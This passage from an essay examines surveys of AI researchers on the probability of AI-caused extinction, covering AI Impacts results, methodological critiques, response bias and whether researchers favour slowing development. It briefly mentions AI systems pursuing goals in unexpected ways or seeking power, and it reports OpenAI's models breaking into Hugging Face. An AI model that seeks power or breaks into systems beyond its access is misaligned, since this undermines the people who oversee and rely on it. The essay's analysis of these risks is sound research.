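Whether this is a rise depends on which version of the question the 2024 figure is for. In 2023, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% when the question was about inability to control AI. For the other two versions, the share was between 41% and 50%. So concern rose if the 2024 figure is for the broad version, and stayed roughly level if it is for the control version.

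Because the response rate was low, a rise in the share of worried respondents may not reflect a change of opinion in the field. The share would also go up if worried researchers were only slightly more likely than their colleagues to answer in 2023, but much more likely in 2024. The newest answers are also two years old, from before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and before Anthropic and OpenAI called for a way to slow down.

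### Sooner, but no more dangerous

Researchers changed their views about when AI would surpass people much more than their views about its danger. In 2016, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. That date was 2060 in the 2022 forecast and 2047 in the 2023 forecast, a shift of 13 years in a single year.

So even if the estimated probability of extinction stayed the same, researchers came to expect the danger much sooner. Whether that counts as more concern depends partly on how you define concern. Someone who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe will usually care more if it might happen before they retire.

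These dates are not very reliable, though. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, the 2023 forecast was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for every task. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

Researchers have also underestimated how soon AI would gain at least one important ability. In 2023 they thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts put the chance of AI solving one by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. An OpenAI model solved one in 2026.

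This is a good reason not to treat the 5% as a measurement of the actual risk. It matters less for whether concern fell, because that depends on what researchers believe, even if they are wrong.

### Worried optimists

Many researchers who see a serious risk of catastrophe are optimistic about AI. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. On average, respondents put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 23% and of an extremely bad one at 9%.

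In these surveys, optimism about AI and belief in its danger often go together. A technology executive who talks cheerfully about curing diseases may therefore have the same views as a typical respondent. Readers of the optimistic essays of 2023 and 2024, however, often took the optimism as a sign that the writers no longer believed in the danger.

More than half of respondents also said that concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. Presumably many of them thought the public worried about the wrong things, or for the wrong reasons.

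Their answers about specific traits are consistent with this. AI Impacts asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals, which is the first half of Yudkowsky's argument. But the second half is that AI systems would take actions to gain power, and this was the only trait the median respondent considered less likely than not. If most researchers believe this, it makes sense for them to assign a small but real probability to extinction.

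### Thomas Dietterich's objection

AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main scientific association for AI researchers, to take part in its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them reflected the views of people who already feared extinction. He particularly disliked being told to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which some researchers doubt will ever happen. He argued that almost any answer can sound alarming if the questions take this for granted.

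He is right about the question on "extremely bad" outcomes. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 60% chance that such machines will ever exist, and a 5% chance that they would be disastrous if they did. The researcher would answer 5%, but would put the overall risk of disaster from them at 3%. A newspaper that reported the 5% without saying that it assumes the machines exist would exaggerate the researcher's fear.

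The objection is weaker against the direct questions about extinction, which ask about future advances in AI without requiring respondents to assume that AI will outperform people. The median answers to these questions were still 5% or 10%. Asking about extinction might itself put the idea into people's heads, and no survey on the subject can completely avoid that.

Other critics object to surveying AI researchers about these risks at all. They say that expertise in building AI doesn't extend to predicting its effects on society, and that asking researchers for a probability makes a guess look like expertise. They also note that the organisation running the survey has a particular interest in existential risk.

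### Katja Grace's defence

Grace agrees that researchers are poor forecasters. In her defence of the method for AI Impacts, she argues that their guesses are still useful, because people used to claim that nobody who worked on AI was worried about extinction, which would have been very reassuring if true. To counter that claim, the survey only has to show that many researchers take the possibility seriously, so it doesn't matter much whether the right number is 3% or 10%.

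She also addresses the concern that people worried about AI were more likely to respond. The invitation didn't mention risk, and about 95% of the people who answered any question in 2023 finished the survey, so sceptics didn't quit in large numbers when they reached the questions about extinction. Half of the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction.

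Dietterich is one sceptic who refused to take part, and Grace admits that she knows of a few others. In 2024 AI Impacts let people say why they weren't taking part. Only 12 did, and two of them objected to the likely consequences of this kind of research, such as support for slowing AI down. A very small informal poll suggested to Grace that as many as 10% of non-respondents might have had similar reasons.

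In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If 10% of the people who ignored the invitation did so because they thought the risk was negligible, and the rest shared the respondents' views, then 53% of all invited researchers would have given at least 5%, so the median would still be 5%.

But there is little room for error. If 48% of nonrespondents would have given at least 5%, compared with 58% of respondents, the true median would be below 5%. A ten-point gap between respondents and nonrespondents is not unusual. The best evidence against such a gap is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median as other respondents.

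Some known biases would instead lower the estimated risk of extinction. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were less likely than average to respond, and those who responded gave higher probabilities of extinction. Women were also less likely to respond, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Only about one in ten of the people contacted were women, so their lower response rate had little effect on the overall results.

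People may also say 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, one group of college graduates first saw the odds of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Their estimates of existential risk from AI were almost a million times lower than those of people who got the question in a different form. Grace replies that someone who means one in a million, and feels obliged to type a whole number, would type 0 or 1. She also points out that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher numbers than the others. If this theory were right, more thought should make their numbers much lower.

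Grace concedes a more important weakness. The questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody knows how much of the 5% is the chance of extinction alone. Some respondents commented on other disasters, and her impression is that AI researchers often worry more about those. The combined wording doesn't affect the trend in existential risk as a whole, but headlines about a 5% chance of extinction overstate the result.

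### Probability and main worry

The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues seems to contradict all this. Of the 3,718 written answers they categorized, only 3.4% named existential risk as the main worry, and 4.5% named bias.

An imaginary group of 100 researchers shows how both results can be true. Suppose 52 of them think there is at least a 10% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. One of the 52 is almost certain that people are already using AI to spread lies during elections. When somebody asks for her main worry, she says disinformation, because it is happening now and she sees it every day. If 48 others also name something closer to home, the group looks like this:

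| | Main worry is existential risk | Main worry is something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the risk at 10% or more | 3 | 49 | 52 |
| Puts the risk below 10% | 0 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

Most of these researchers see a 10% risk of catastrophe, but 97% of them worry more about something else, so accurate news reports could give different impressions of their views.

The two measures can also move separately. If governments dealt with election disinformation and ten of the 49 then named extinction as their main worry, the share would rise from 3% to 13%, even if nobody thought extinction had become more likely. Similarly, a new scandal about chatbots and children could push extinction off the list even if everyone was still just as worried about it.

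In 2023, the AI Impacts survey asked researchers to rate eleven possible dangers over the next thirty years. The spread of false information worried the most respondents, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. 73% said the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their people. The same sample gave a median probability of 5% or 10% for extinction.

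Researchers also distinguished between how important a problem is and how valuable it is to work on now. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gave respondents Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, in which a machine does exactly what you ask for, not what you want. More than half called it a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But only 31% thought it was more valuable to work on today than other problems, while 30% thought it was less valuable.

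Grace considers the University College London survey much weaker than her own. Its response rate was 4%, its researchers chose whom to invite in a way that outsiders can't easily check, and they excluded about a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She has an obvious interest in favoring her own survey, but her criticism of the response rate is fair. Still, the bias would have to be enormous for the true figure to be a majority rather than 3.4%, so it is reasonable to conclude that most AI researchers don't have existential risk at the top of their minds.

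Bias isn't the first concern that comes to researchers' minds either. A gap of about 40 answers out of 3,718 does not support the idea that bias had replaced extinction as the field's main fear.

### Closer to the companies

Some company researchers answer these surveys. When AI Impacts separated them from academics in 2023, both groups gave medians of at least 5%. But many of the people who train the largest models no longer publish much, so the survey can't reach them.

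In August and September 2025, Severin Field and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and from frontier companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about what would follow, with the academics more doubtful than the company researchers that AI would improve itself explosively.

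Published researchers have long disagreed about this too. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 29% of respondents thought it likely that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years, and 47% thought it unlikely. The median answer was about an even chance, as in 2016 and 2022.

If company researchers generally find this scenario more plausible than academics do, surveys of academics probably understate how worried company staff are. Company researchers may find it more plausible because they see unreleased models and watch them do research. But people who join a frontier company are also likely to believe in rapid progress already, and they own shares that will be worth more if they are right. Because the interviews covered only 25 people, chosen by the interviewers, they show that researchers disagree but not how common each view is.

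Of the groups with any connection to the companies, the wider safety community is the most worried. In a February 2026 survey, 59 safety leaders gave a median probability of 25%, and a mean of 34%, for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2033. The respondents were attending a conference on existential security, so they were self-selected.

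Even they were less concerned than the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, whose median risk estimate was around 50%. However, that audience's question set no deadline and referred to AI development continuing unimpeded.

### Do researchers want to slow down?

In 2023 AI Impacts asked 675 researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. It told them to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, so slowing down would not put any project behind its competitors.

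Half a year after the Future of Life Institute called for a pause, the researchers surveyed were almost evenly divided over whether AI progress should be slower or faster. About 35% preferred slower progress, though only 5% wanted it much slower. About 38% preferred faster progress, and 27% were content with the speed at the time.

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. He saw this as a sign that unease had spread well beyond safety campaigners. The result doesn't establish a large change from the AI Impacts findings, because AI Impacts had asked a different question, possibly of different kinds of people. It had asked about AI progress in general and hadn't offered stopping as an answer. A researcher could want faster progress on medical AI and still want OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down.

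The change is believable, since AI had advanced a great deal and some company leaders were asking for a slowdown. But measuring it would take a survey with AI Impacts' wording and a similar sample. Even a real majority for slowing down wouldn't prove that researchers had become more afraid of extinction. Some might want more time for schools and employers to adjust, or for software companies to fix the flaws that new models keep finding.

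### The missing survey

Nobody has published a repeated, representative survey of staff at frontier AI companies, and the 1,386 signatures that *Pacing the Frontier* eventually gathered do not substitute for one.

Such a survey wouldn't need to be very large. If 400 randomly chosen employees at a company answered, the result would usually be within five percentage points of the true figure. Repeating it each year would reveal a change of about seven points or more. The survey should ask each person for the probability of a specific outcome by a specific date and, in a separate question, for their main worry. It should also record who works on safety.

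Surveying the same people each year would be better still, because it would separate changes of mind from changes in who was surveyed. AI Impacts can't do this because it draws a new sample each time. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys a standing panel of AI experts, whose median member expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. A similar panel of company staff could show whether the people who were worried in 2023 had become less worried by 2026.

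The companies have the staff lists needed to survey a random sample of employees, but they have reasons not to share them. If a survey found that a third of employees feared human extinction, it would interest regulators, journalists and the lawyers suing these companies. Employees would also need to trust that their answers were anonymous, which may be difficult at a company that recently fired safety researchers over how they handled information.
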